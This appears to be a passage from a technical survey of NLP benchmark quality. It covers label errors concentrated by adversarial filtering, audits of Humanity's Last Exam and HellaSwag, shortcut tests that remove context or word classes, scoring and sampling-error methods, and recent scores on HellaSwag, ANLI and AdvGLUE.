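The same problem affects their finding that compression often improves robustness. They compressed the 13-billion-parameter base model by replacing its large weight matrices with products of smaller ones. Under the most aggressive setting of one method, the drop on SST-2 went from 18.8 points to −0.6, so the model did slightly better on altered text. Asante and colleagues argue mathematically that compression should bring some benefit because it removes the smallest components of each matrix, which should make the output less sensitive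 to small changes in the input. But heavy compression can also damage a model's ability to do the task. A drop near zero could therefore reflect either robustness or poor performance on both clean and altered text, and the clean accuracy is needed to tell which.

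## Checking the labels and looking for shortcuts

Adversarial filtering keeps mislabeled items along with hard ones, so labeling mistakes that are rare among the candidates can be common in the finished benchmark.

### How filtering concentrates wrong labels

Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates have the wrong label. The adversary's answer differs from the label on 90% of those, often because its answer is correct, and on 10% of the correctly labeled items.

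| | Mislabeled | Sound | Mislabeled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Items the filter keeps | 45 | 95 | 32% |

In general, let p be the mislabeled share of the candidates, a the adversary's failure rate on mislabeled items and b its failure rate on sound ones. After filtering, the mislabeled share is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The result depends heavily on b, which falls as adversaries improve. With p and a unchanged, 9% of the kept items are mislabeled if the adversary fails on half the sound items, and 70% are if it fails on only 2%. This fits ANLI's later rounds, where disputed labels made up a larger share of the apparent errors.

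Wrong labels also cap the score. Someone who answered all 140 kept items correctly would score only 68%, because the answer key is wrong on 45 of them.

Human verification lowers the share of mislabeled items but rarely removes them all. Suppose reviewers throw out 36 of the 45 mislabeled items and, by mistake, five of the 95 sound ones. Nine of the remaining 99 items, or about 9%, are still mislabeled, nearly twice the share before filtering. A second review with the same success rates would bring this down to about 2%, but only if its misses were unrelated to those of the first. They probably would be related, since the second group is likely to find the same nine labels convincing.

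Checks such as ANLI's verification and AdvGLUE's five-person vote are good at catching slips and ambiguous wording. They are worse at catching mistakes that reviewers share with the writer or that only a specialist would notice. They also remove some sound items that people find difficult.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Reviewers' time and expertise matter most when the questions are very hard. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of expert-level questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Phan and colleagues tested proposed questions on frontier models and rejected those that the models could answer. Expert reviewers then judged the rest, but their instructions did not require them to verify a written solution if that would take more than five minutes. Phan and colleagues warn that a question is not necessarily good just because models fail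 to answer it.

Later checks found many doubtful answers. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of questions, and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health, or 25% if disagreement is counted more strictly. The research company FutureHouse, using human review and AI analysis, found that published literature contradicted about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The range from 18% to 29% for similar material shows how much an error rate depends on who checks and what they count as an error.

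In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the problem, the answer and the written solution separately, and several models attempted each question eight times. Internal experts then made the final decisions, accepting 668 questions unchanged, repairing 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. The uncertain ones aren't necessarily wrong, because the team repaired questions only in the five subject areas where it thought it could settle what was correct.

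One repaired question is about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The task was to give the acceptance rate when the same model plays both roles. The original answer was less than 100%, because different hardware routines give slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, the result of the algorithm's acceptance formula. An engineer could still defend the original answer, so even a careful correction can depend on how someone reads the question.

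The next table gives accuracy on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. The last two columns cover only questions whose problem or answer changed.

| | All, original | All, repaired | Gain in points | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 7.8 | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 7.9 | 20.0% | 50.2% |
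| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 10.0 | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 8.8 | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 8.2 | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 11.5 | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 9.1 | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Zhai and colleagues report an average gain of 7 to 10 points, and the seven models here gained about nine. The models' ranking stayed the same, except that the repairs broke one tie. For most models, the gain on all questions is about 26% of the gain on the changed ones, which implies that the team changed the problem or answer in roughly a quarter of the text-only questions.

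Some of the gain may come from the repair method. Models generated candidate repairs, and strong disagreement between the models' answers and the answer key could trigger a new review. Experts made the final decisions, but they were more likely to recheck an answer in the key that differed from the models' answers than a wrong one that matched them. That would move the key toward the models' answers.

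#### Did the screening cause the errors?

GPT-5.2 failed 86% of the questions that later needed a new problem or answer, and about 60% of the rest. The faulty questions therefore make up about 34% of its failures but only 26% of the whole set. Screening the set again by keeping only the questions GPT-5.2 got wrong would raise the share of faulty questions further.

But this doesn't show that the original screening, which used different models, caused the high error rate. FutureHouse blames the incentives under which people wrote the questions. Very difficult subject matter and five-minute reviews could also have led to many errors, even without screening. Separating these causes would require comparing the error rate of the accepted questions with that of a sample the models answered correctly and the builders rejected. Zhai and colleagues started from the finished benchmark, so they couldn't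 make this comparison.

### The HellaSwag audit

HellaSwag has a different weak point, its machine-written distractors. Chizhov and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash annotate all 10,042 items in the validation set, the split on which most developers report scores. Gemini saw each item with the answer marked correct in the key.

| Problem | All items | ActivityNet | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
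| Grammar errors or typos in the context | 30.9% | 46.1% | 23.6% |
| Grammar errors or typos in the right ending | 24.1% | 17.3% | 27.3% |
| Grammar errors or typos in at least one distractor | 68.6% | 54.6% | 75.2% |
| Incoherent context | 4.0% | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| Incoherent right ending | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Right ending makes no sense in the context | 3.2% | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| At least one implausible distractor | 85.1% | 67.8% | 93.3% |
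| Several correct endings | 8.0% | 11.7% | 6.2% |
| The key's answer is not the best one | 1.1% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Ethical concerns | 4.7% | 2.8% | 5.5% |

Wrong answers are supposed to be wrong, so Gemini was instructed to call an ending "implausible" only if it was garbled or incoherent in itself, whatever the context. For example, one WikiHow distractor recommends improving the color of a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" seats. WikiHow's higher rate of implausible endings is consistent with its endings being longer.

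Some of these faults lower scores and others raise them. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, got 62% of all items right. It scored 54% on items with an incoherent context and 38% on items where the right ending was incoherent, but 65% where a distractor contained errors. The other models followed the same pattern. A HellaSwag score therefore reflects a mix of common sense, tolerance for bad writing and the ability to spot bad writing.

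#### How many items are faulty?

Chizhov and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Edwin Chen, who examined 300 HellaSwag items in a 2023 blog post and found errors in 36%. Sampling error on 300 items is only about five points either way, so it can't explain the gap between 36% and 85.1%. The figure depends far more on what counts as a fault. In Gemini's annotations, at most 12.3% of items have a fault that could make the key unfair, which means the right ending makes no sense, several endings are correct, or another ending is better than the key's. Counting every garbled distractor as well raises the share to at least 85.1%.

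Two people separately annotated 100 items as a check on Gemini, and the results suggest treating several of these rates with caution:

- **Implausible distractors:** The two people agreed with each other on only 40% of items, less than two people would by flipping coins. Gemini agreed with one of them on 79% and with the other on 47%. The 85.1% is therefore the least certain of the main figures, although it is the most striking.
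- **Several correct endings:** Gemini's lists of equally good alternatives hardly overlapped with either person's, at 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two people's own lists overlapped at 0.07. Chizhov and colleagues considered this category too subjective to use in their further analysis.
- **Best answer:** The two people chose a different best ending from Gemini's on 11% and 5% of items. Gemini almost always agreed with the key, perhaps because it had seen it, so the true rate of disputed answers is probably higher than 1.1%.
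- **Grammar and typos:** Agreement was better here, between 69% and 86% for each pair of annotators.

For the rarer faults, the researchers checked 20 items that Gemini had flagged in each category and found that at least 60% of the flags were correct.

### Answers without the context

In the same audit, Chizhov and colleagues measured how much ten models needed the context. They tested the models on complete items, then with the context and activity label removed, and then with "Lorem ipsum" filler in their place. On average, 68% of the models' answers stayed the same without the context, and the filler gave similar results.

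That figure does not mean that models can answer 68% of HellaSwag questions correctly from the endings alone. The next table shows the two measures separately for four of the models. The accuracies without the context are calculated from the audit's breakdown of answers.

| | Accuracy with context | Accuracy without | Same answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45% | 37% | 71% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62% | 47% | 69% |
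| OLMo 2 32B | 87% | 65% | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, choosing from a list | 92% | 70% | 70% |

Pythia kept 71% of its answers when the context was removed, but more than half of those were wrong both with and without it. Accuracy without the context is therefore a more useful measure of shortcuts than the share of answers kept. Qwen scored 70% without the context, compared with 25% for guessing, so for this model only the part of the scale above 70% depends on the context.

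For 75% of the items, at least one of the ten models answered correctly without the context. That alone doesn't show that the items contain shortcuts, because if ten models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 94% of items. The overlap between models is better evidence of shortcuts. At least five models were right on 50% of the items, compared with 8% for independent guessing, and all ten were right on 18%, which would almost never happen by guessing.

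Song and Park (2026) provide a comparison with other benchmarks in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*. They masked every token of the question and tested three open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on 1,000 items from each benchmark.

| | Complete item | Question masked |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| ARC (school science) | 91.4% | 40.5% |
| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 60.2% | 32.5% |
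| CommonsenseQA | 83.4% | 26.7% |

Accuracy fell by far the least on HellaSwag. On CommonsenseQA, whose name suggests that it tests a similar ability, accuracy fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing, so a common-sense test isn't necessarily solvable from its answer options alone.

#### The length of the answer

Chizhov and colleagues scored most models by likelihood. With this method, the model processes each of the four endings separately, and its answer is the ending whose tokens are most probable on average. The first words of a text are harder to predict than later ones, so longer endings tend to score higher. Llama 3.2 1B got 72% of items right when the correct ending was the longest, and 59% otherwise. In half the items, the shortest ending is more than 17% shorter than the longest.

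The right ending is the longest in about 23% of items and the shortest in another 23%, so a program that always picked the longest or the shortest would do no better than guessing. The scoring method, though, helps a model on some items and hurts it on others for reasons unrelated to common sense. Using the total probability instead of the average doesn't solve this, because it favors short endings.

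#### BenCheck

Chizhov and colleagues packaged their tests as BenCheck, free software for auditing multiple-choice benchmarks. The tests cover missing context, answer length, answer position and grammar. Another test replaces the correct answer with "none of the above" and counts how often the model switches to it.

They also ran BenCheck on three other benchmarks with two options per item, using Google's Gemma 3 12B. On PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks, the model scored 86.4% with the question and 77.1% without it. Global PIQA, a newer, manually corrected version, had fewer grammar errors in its questions, but its English items were just as easy to answer without the question, at 79.7%. This shows that clean text alone does not prevent shortcuts. On WinoGrande, where the options are single words, the score without the question fell to about chance, 49.8%, as it should.

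The package is more useful for describing a benchmark than for repairing it. Chizhov and colleagues warn that removing every flagged item from HellaSwag would eliminate most of the ActivityNet portion and leave a narrow test based on how-to articles.

### Deleting the nouns or the verbs

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, used a finer test than removing the whole context. They deleted one class of words at a time from NLI items. Without its nouns, a hypothesis like "The man is not selling his car" becomes "The is not selling his", and a reader can't tell whether it follows from the premise. A model that still finds the right label must be using some other cue, such as the "not".

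They report how much of a model's performance above chance survives:

R = 100 × (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (original accuracy − chance).

RoBERTa, for example, scored 87.8% on MNLI. Without any nouns, it kept 72% of its lead over the 33.3% expected from guessing, for an accuracy of about 72.5%. The ANLI columns below average the three rounds.

| R, in percent | MNLI, no nouns | MNLI, no verbs | RTE, no nouns | RTE, no verbs | ANLI, no nouns | ANLI, no verbs |
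|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72 | 81 | 19 | 85 | 24 | 66 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 74 | 40 | 73 | 29 | 60 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 79 | 30 | 76 | 19 | 49 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 76 | 40 | 66 | 14 | 50 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 66 | 29 | 76 | 25 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 71 | 48 | 75 | 26 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 64 | 37 | 73 | 25 | 58 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 50 | 17 | 63 | 23 | 47 |
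| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 43 | 60 | 34 | 87 | 38 | 68 |

Removing nouns reduced performance far less on MNLI than on ANLI for every system that answers directly. Removing verbs did less harm than removing nouns on all three datasets. Model size made little difference, as the two OLMo models show.

Damaged text also makes many models overuse one label. DeepSeek gave the same label to 87% of MNLI items without nouns, compared with 52% of the originals. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this where they could, by subtracting each label's average score across all items before choosing the highest-scoring label. Without the correction, DeepSeek's 49 on MNLI would have been 22. Mistral and Grok don't provide the scores needed for this correction, so their rows may understate what they retained.

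#### Shortcuts or memory

MNLI is old and widely copied, so models might have memorized it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found no sign that memorization explains the result. Accuracy fell about as much on items whose premises appear in OLMo's public training data as on the others.

A classifier that saw only the hypothesis got 54.3% of MNLI right but 42% to 43% of ANLI, which suggests that ANLI's human writers left fewer clues. For the two OLMo models and Qwen, removing nouns hurt performance less on the MNLI items that this classifier could solve than on the rest. Keeping only nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not" and "never", hurt performance more on those same items.

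The best evidence comes from 368 new items based on Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Two language models wrote most of the hypotheses, some in MNLI's style and others under instructions to avoid its known clues, and volunteers checked the labels. When nouns were removed, all eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). When only nouns and verbs were left, every model tested this way kept more on the items written to avoid the clues.

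Most of these items have a label from only one volunteer, and the hypotheses written without clues are longer, so the two styles differ in more than their clues. The models scored between 93% and 98% on the unaltered clue-free items, so they can draw such inferences when they have to, but we can't tell from a high MNLI score whether they did.

#### How a reasoning model differs

Grok 4.7, which works through a problem before answering, was the only exception to the gap between MNLI and ANLI. With nouns removed, it kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. It scored higher on intact ANLI items (77.9%) than on intact MNLI items (71.8%).

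This result comes from one model tested on 400 items per task, without the correction for favorite labels, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis advise caution. Like the other models, Grok kept more on the new items in MNLI's style (50%) than on those in the clue-free style (42%). It is therefore unclear whether reasoning models in general depend less on shortcuts.

### Audits make mistakes too

An auditing model has the same kinds of weakness as the models under test. This matters especially for a filtered benchmark, which consists of items that models tend to get wrong. In the example at the start of this section, suppose an auditing model flags all 45 mislabeled items but also wrongly flags 40% of the 95 sound ones. Then 38 of the 83 flagged items are sound, and deleting all 83 would remove many of the difficult items that the benchmark was meant to collect.

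Automatic checks also miss errors. Song and Park replaced wrong options with unrelated city names and flagged questions that models still got wrong. They compared the flags with expert labels on 373 MMLU questions, nine of which the experts considered flawed. The method flagged two questions, both among the nine, and adding a language-model classifier raised the number of flawed questions found to four. Such a tool can therefore help reviewers decide where to look first, but the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a question is sound.

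Software errors can also invalidate an audit. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe what went wrong when they audited five safety benchmarks with two small models. Their program changed the answer labels in a part of the item that the scorer never read, so every TruthfulQA and BBQ prompt stayed the same, which would have made the models look perfectly stable. The program that extracted answers from a model's text could read only 44% of them and counted the rest as wrong. They introduced a third error while fixing the first. None of these errors would have been visible in the final table, though the paper is a case study and doesn't estimate how common such failures are.

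### An audit procedure

The following procedure combines these tests and guards against most of the errors above.

1. **Sample before and after filtering.** Draw about 300 items at random from the finished benchmark and, if the builders kept them, 300 from the candidates they rejected. A higher error rate in the finished set suggests that the filter concentrated mistakes. If 10% of items are faulty, a sample of 300 gives a margin of about three points either way.
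2. **Relabel blind.** Give each item to at least two qualified people who can see neither the key nor any model's answer. Let them answer "more than one" or "none", and give them enough time to work the item out. Have another expert settle disagreements with the key, and record wrong labels separately from ambiguous items and bad writing.
3. **Remove the context.** Test several models on complete items, on items without the context and on items with filler text. Report accuracy next to the score for guessing, as well as the share of unchanged answers. Inspect some of the altered prompts and count the answers that the software could not read.
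4. **Train an option-only baseline.** Removing the context tests clues that a model already recognizes. A classifier trained only on the options, or only on NLI hypotheses, can also learn clues specific to the dataset. Use the training split for this, and report results separately for the test items the classifier gets right and wrong.
5. **Check length and position.** Calculate what a program would score by always choosing the longest option, the shortest option or a given position. Then compare the model's accuracy on items where the right answer is longest with its accuracy on the rest.
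6. **Score twice.** Report results on the full set and on the items that passed human review, and publish the reviewers' decisions so that others can dispute them.

A model may score well without the context simply because it has already learned the answers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found this on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Without the evidence passages, models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, although a classifier detected no useful clues in the wording of the questions. This would be a serious fault in a test of reading, though harmless in a test of medical knowledge.

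Language models can help rank items for review, especially in a large benchmark, but people should check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged items. An auditor who deletes items only because models' answers differ from the answer key is filtering the benchmark again, this time in a way that raises the models' scores.

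## Running the tests and reading current scores

Two developers can run the same model on the same benchmark and report scores several points apart because they read the model's answers differently, put different examples in the prompt or used different splits. On the smaller test sets, chance alone can also move a score by several points.

### Likelihoods and written answers

There are three common ways to get a model's answer to a multiple-choice item:

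- **Option likelihood.** The software adds each option to the context in turn and picks the one that the model rates as most probable. The model never sees the options side by side.
- **Label likelihood.** The prompt lists the options, and the software compares the probability of each letter or label as the next word.
- **Generation.** The prompt lists the options and the model writes an answer, which software or another model then has to interpret.

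Chizhov and colleagues scored two instruction-tuned models on HellaSwag by option likelihood and by generation. Qwen 2.5 32B got 84% by likelihood and 92% by generation, while OLMo 2 32B got 87% and 86%. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on the scoring method.

When a model generates its answer, it can compare the options and rule out the worst ones, but it also has to follow the instruction to reply with a number. Small models often can't follow that instruction reliably, so Chizhov and colleagues scored theirs only by likelihood.

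### How length normalization changes the answer

The likelihood of an option is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Software adds up their logarithms instead, which gives the same ranking. For an option with n tokens and B bytes (roughly, characters), the three usual scores are:

- total = Σ log P(token, given everything before it)
- mean = total / n
- byte-normalized = total / B

All three scores are negative, and the option with the score closest to zero is taken as the model's answer. One HellaSwag item, labeled "Roof shingle removal", begins with a man sitting on a roof. The log-likelihoods below are invented, and the token counts treat each word as one token and the final period as another.

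| Ending | Tokens | Total | Mean | Byte-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is using wrap to wrap a pair of skis." | 10 | −35.0 | −3.50 | −0.95 |
| "is ripping level tiles off." | 6 | −19.8 | −3.30 | −0.73 |
| "is holding a Rubik's cube." | 6 | **−18.0** | −3.00 | −0.69 |
| "starts pulling up roofing on a roof." | 8 | −20.0 | **−2.50** | **−0.56** |

The Rubik's cube ending has the highest total, but the last ending, which is correct, has the highest mean. Each extra token lowers the total, and the correct ending loses on that score because it is two tokens longer than the Rubik's cube ending. Using the mean removes that penalty but can favor a wrong ending padded with predictable words.

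The mean also depends on how a model's tokenizer splits words. If the tokenizer split "roofing" in two, n would rise from 8 to 9. The byte count is the same for every model, so byte normalization is better for comparing models with different tokenizers. The byte-normalized score still correlates with the length of the option, as the other two scores do. Anyone publishing a HellaSwag score should therefore state which of the three methods they used.

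### Examples in the prompt and reasoning

*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six base models on five NLI benchmarks, including round 3 of ANLI. It scored answers by label likelihood and varied the number of worked examples in the prompt. Without examples, the models did poorly on every benchmark except αNLI, which asks which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of events. A single example improved scores substantially, a fourth or fifth added little, and the gains stopped at around ten.

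Examples in the prompt matter less for models already trained to follow instructions. *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) tested six of these models on ANLI's round 3. Each model's best prompt beat the prompt without examples by 2.4 to 6.8 points. One model did best with a single example and another with 55, so no one number suits every model. These gains are probably a little too high, because each is the best of many settings tried on the same items. The scores are macro-F1, which averages a separate score for each of the three labels, so they are not directly comparable with accuracies.

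A model's preference for one label can lower its score even on intact text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this preference, which raised OLMo 3 32B's average ANLI accuracy from 61.6% to 64.0% with the same prompt.

The effect of reasoning on ANLI is harder to isolate. In one study, Grok 4.7, which can't run without reasoning, came first with 77.9%, and Qwen3.8-27B came second with 75.2% with its reasoning switched off. Grok answered only 400 items per task, so sampling error could explain the difference. The study also did not test any model both with and without reasoning.

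### Splits and sampling error

HellaSwag scores usually come from the public validation split, because the benchmark's builders keep the test answers private. Madaan and colleagues used ANLI's development set, while Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used its test set. AdvGLUE has a hidden test set and a much smaller public development set.

The number of items determines the sampling error, which is the uncertainty that comes from having drawn these items and not others like them. For accuracy p on n items, the 95% margin of error is approximately

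1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

| Test set | Items | Accuracy | Margin, in points either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, validation | 10,042 | 95% | 0.4 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 1,200 | 70% | 2.6 |
| AdvGLUE's RTE task, test | 304 | 79% | 4.6 |
| AdvGLUE's RTE task, development | 81 | 79% | 8.9 |

The margin of error on RTE is nearly twice as large on AdvGLUE's development set as on its test set. The development set has 81 RTE items, so each is worth 1.2 points, and a score of 79% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 70% to 88%. Averaging the five tasks reduces the margin, but it is still about three points for a model that averages about 85% on the development set.

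These margins are too small if the items are not independent. AdvGLUE can contain several altered versions of one sentence, and a model that gets one version wrong may get the others wrong for the same reason. The formula also leaves out the effects of the prompt and the scoring method, which can be much larger than the sampling error, as the HellaSwag results for Qwen show. Finally, the formula only covers uncertainty about the model's score on similar items selected in the same way, so a narrow margin on HellaSwag doesn't make the score a precise estimate of common sense.

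### Comparing models on the same items

When two models answer the same questions, they share much of the chance variation in their scores, because both face the same easy and hard items. A paired comparison accounts for this by counting the items that only one of them answers correctly.

*How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) compares models' HellaSwag answers at two points in their training. It counts the answers that changed from wrong to right ("corrected") and from right to wrong ("lost"), each as a share of all 10,042 questions. The corrected share minus the lost share is the change in accuracy.

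Suppose a model improves from 80% to 81%. If the two scores came from separate sets of 10,042 questions, the margin on the difference would be 1.1 points, so the gain could be chance. Now suppose that both scores come from the same questions, with 3% of answers corrected and 2% lost. With c for the corrected share and l for the lost share, the margin is

1.96 × √((c + l − (c − l)²) / n),

or about 0.4 points. The same one-point gain is now clearly larger than the sampling error.

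This calculation needs the result for every item, but many reports give only the average. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that researchers should publish these results by default. Its OpenEval archive contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models, in a common format.

### Why GLUE minus AdvGLUE is not a paired measure

A model's GLUE and AdvGLUE averages come from different items, so the difference between them doesn't isolate the damage done by an attack. AdvGLUE includes only the sentences for which an attack succeeded and survived curation, and these may have been easier or harder than the average GLUE item before the attack. Its 747 human-written items have no unaltered version to compare against.

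A paired measure compares each altered item with its own original. Asante and colleagues write the drop in accuracy as

Δ = (1/N) Σᵢ (1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ] − 1[f(xᵢ′) = yᵢ]).

xᵢ is the original item, xᵢ′ is its altered version, yᵢ is the right answer and f is the model. Each bracketed term is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Take a model that scores 90% on GLUE and an adversarial set of 125 items, of which 100 are altered and 25 are human-written. The model gets 80 of the altered items and five of the human-written ones right, or 85 of 125 (68%). The unpaired gap is 22 points. To get the paired drop, the tester also runs the model on the 100 originals:

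| | Altered version right | Altered version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 78 | 17 | 95 |
| Original wrong | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The model's correct answers fall from 95 to 80, a paired drop of 15 points. The other seven points of the unpaired gap come from the choice of items. The table also gives the attack success rate as AdvGLUE defines it, which is 17 of the 95 items the model originally got right, or about 18%.

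A tester can pair each altered item in AdvGLUE's development set with its original, because the altered items come from GLUE's public development sets. The human-written items need a separate score. If an original has several altered versions, the tester should average over them first, so that sentences with many versions don't dominate the result. Pairing does not help if the alteration has changed the correct answer, so the tester still needs to check the labels.

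### HellaSwag is saturated for strong models

| Model | Year | Split | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 2019 | Test | Fine-tuned | 47.3% |
| RoBERTa | 2019 | Test | Fine-tuned | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Test | Prompted with ten examples | 95.3% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 2025 | Validation | Option likelihood, no examples | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2025 | Validation | Generation, no examples | 92% |

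GPT-4 came within 0.3 points of the human score on HellaSwag in 2023, a gap smaller than the sampling error. Faulty items also limit how much further scores can meaningfully rise. HellaSwag has therefore been of little use for ranking the strongest models since then. The lower scores in the last two rows are from much smaller models.

Developers still use HellaSwag to evaluate small models and base models. Chizhov and colleagues note that it appears in the reports on Gemma 3 and OLMo 3, two recent families of open models. Scoring options by likelihood works even for a model that can't follow a prompt, and 10,042 items are enough to detect small improvements.

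*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) shows why other benchmarks can be worse than HellaSwag. It tested small models without examples in the prompt and had to drop several of those benchmarks. On LAMBADA, every model scored 0%. On BoolQ, RTE and CommonsenseQA, the models always gave the most common answer. HellaSwag was one of five benchmarks whose scores varied by at least two points and ranked the models in a plausible order, given how well they predicted held-out text.

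The agreement is weak evidence that the benchmarks are valid, because the study selected them partly for that agreement. The study does show that HellaSwag can separate models that other tests cannot. HellaSwag is a poor test of common sense, but that may not matter much to a developer comparing two training methods, who mainly needs to know which one produces the better language model. Chizhov and colleagues, who are otherwise very critical of HellaSwag, also think it can be useful for such comparisons alongside other benchmarks.

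### ANLI still separates models

Some studies report ANLI scores only for round 3, while others report only the average of all three rounds.

| Model | Year | Split | Method | Round 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 2019 | Test | Fine-tuned, including on ANLI | 44.4% | 55.7% |
| XLNet | 2019 | Test | Fine-tuned, including on ANLI | 48.3% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | Development | Label likelihood, with examples | At most 70% | |
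| OLMo 3 32B | 2026 | Test | Label likelihood, five examples | 60.8% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o | 2026 | Test | Prompted, no examples | | 71.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2026 | Test | Label likelihood, no examples | | 75.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 2026 | Test, first 400 items per task | Generation after reasoning | | 77.9% |

(The scores for OLMo 3 include the correction for label preferences. RoBERTa's are low partly because models of this type were the adversaries in rounds 2 and 3.)

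Average ANLI scores overstate performance on round 3 because round 1 is much easier. OLMo 3 32B averaged 66.7% but scored 60.8% on round 3, so we can't conclude from Grok's 77.9% average that it would clearly beat Llama's 70% on round 3.

#### The picture in 2024

Madaan and colleagues wanted to know whether NLI benchmarks had become useless. NLI had been one of the main tests of language understanding, but GPT-3's was the only report on a major language model that had included an NLI benchmark.

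On ANLI, larger Llama and Mistral models did better than smaller ones and far better than a fine-tuned BERT, but none exceeded 70%. The best models reached 80% to 90% on some of the other benchmarks.

They also trained two models from scratch, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens each. The larger model began to improve on ANLI after 250 billion tokens and passed BERT after 500 billion, but its progress was uneven. The rank correlation between its accuracy and the order of the checkpoints was 0.67, where 1 would mean that accuracy never fell from one checkpoint to the next. ANLI can therefore show whether a large model is improving over a long stretch of training, but a small change between neighboring checkpoints is weak evidence of progress or decline.

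#### When people disagree about the answer

A model can also lose points on questions that have no single right answer. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 of Llama 3.1 405B's errors on MNLI and found some ambiguity in every one. In one item, the premise is that you could annex Cuba but "they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The official label is contradiction, but Llama answered neutral, as did 31 of 100 people.

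These human answers come from ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 new labels for each of about 4,500 items from SNLI, MNLI and αNLI. On the MNLI items, the majority's choice differed from the official label 32% of the time. Scoring against the majority's choice instead of the official label raised Llama 3.1 405B's score from 64.0% to 69.7% and the 70-billion-parameter version's from 57.7% to 67.5%. The ChaosNLI items are harder than MNLI as a whole, so these figures do not mean that a third of all MNLI labels are wrong.

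Accuracy also fell as human disagreement rose, especially for the largest model. As an alternative to accuracy, Madaan and colleagues compared the probability each model gave each label with the share of people who chose it. Larger models came closer to the human distribution, but all were much further from it than two groups of people are from each other.

ChaosNLI contains no ANLI items, so this analysis can't show how many errors on ANLI are reasonable disagreements. ANLI's writers had an incentive to find borderline cases, but its verifiers removed many of them. Someone would have to collect new labels for ANLI to find out how far above 78% a perfect reader could score.

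### AdvGLUE scores have risen, but the protocols differ

| Model | Year | Split | Method | Average over five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 2021 | Test | Fine-tuned on GLUE | 33.7% |
| DeBERTa-Large | 2021 | Test | Fine-tuned on GLUE | 60.9% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Probably test | Generation, no examples | 78.2% |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | Probably development | Generation | 71.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | Probably development | Generation | 72.1% |
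| GPT-5 mini | 2025 | Probably development | Generation | 79.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 2025 | Probably development | Generation | 85.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | Probably development | Generation | 83.3% |

The last five rows come from an updated version of *aiXamine*, published in August 2026, and their averages are calculated from its scores on each task. *aiXamine* labels some models by family only, so its "GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini and its "Claude-4.5" is Claude Haiku 4.5. These are smaller, cheaper models, so their results are weak evidence of how the flagship models of late 2026 would score. *aiXamine* tested none of those flagship models.

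The splits are inferred from the reported numbers. *aiXamine* probably used the public development set, because it tested 576 items, far fewer than the 4,978 in the hidden test set, and its percentages fit the development set's task sizes. GPT-4's 92.2% on QQP probably comes from the test set, because it matches 389 correct answers out of 422 there, and no number of correct answers out of the development set's 78 rounds to 92.2%.

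The apparent seven-point decline from GPT-4 to GPT-4o is poor evidence that the newer model is less robust. The two scores come from different studies, with different prompts and probably different items, and *aiXamine* also used another language model, GPT-oss-120B, to judge the answers.

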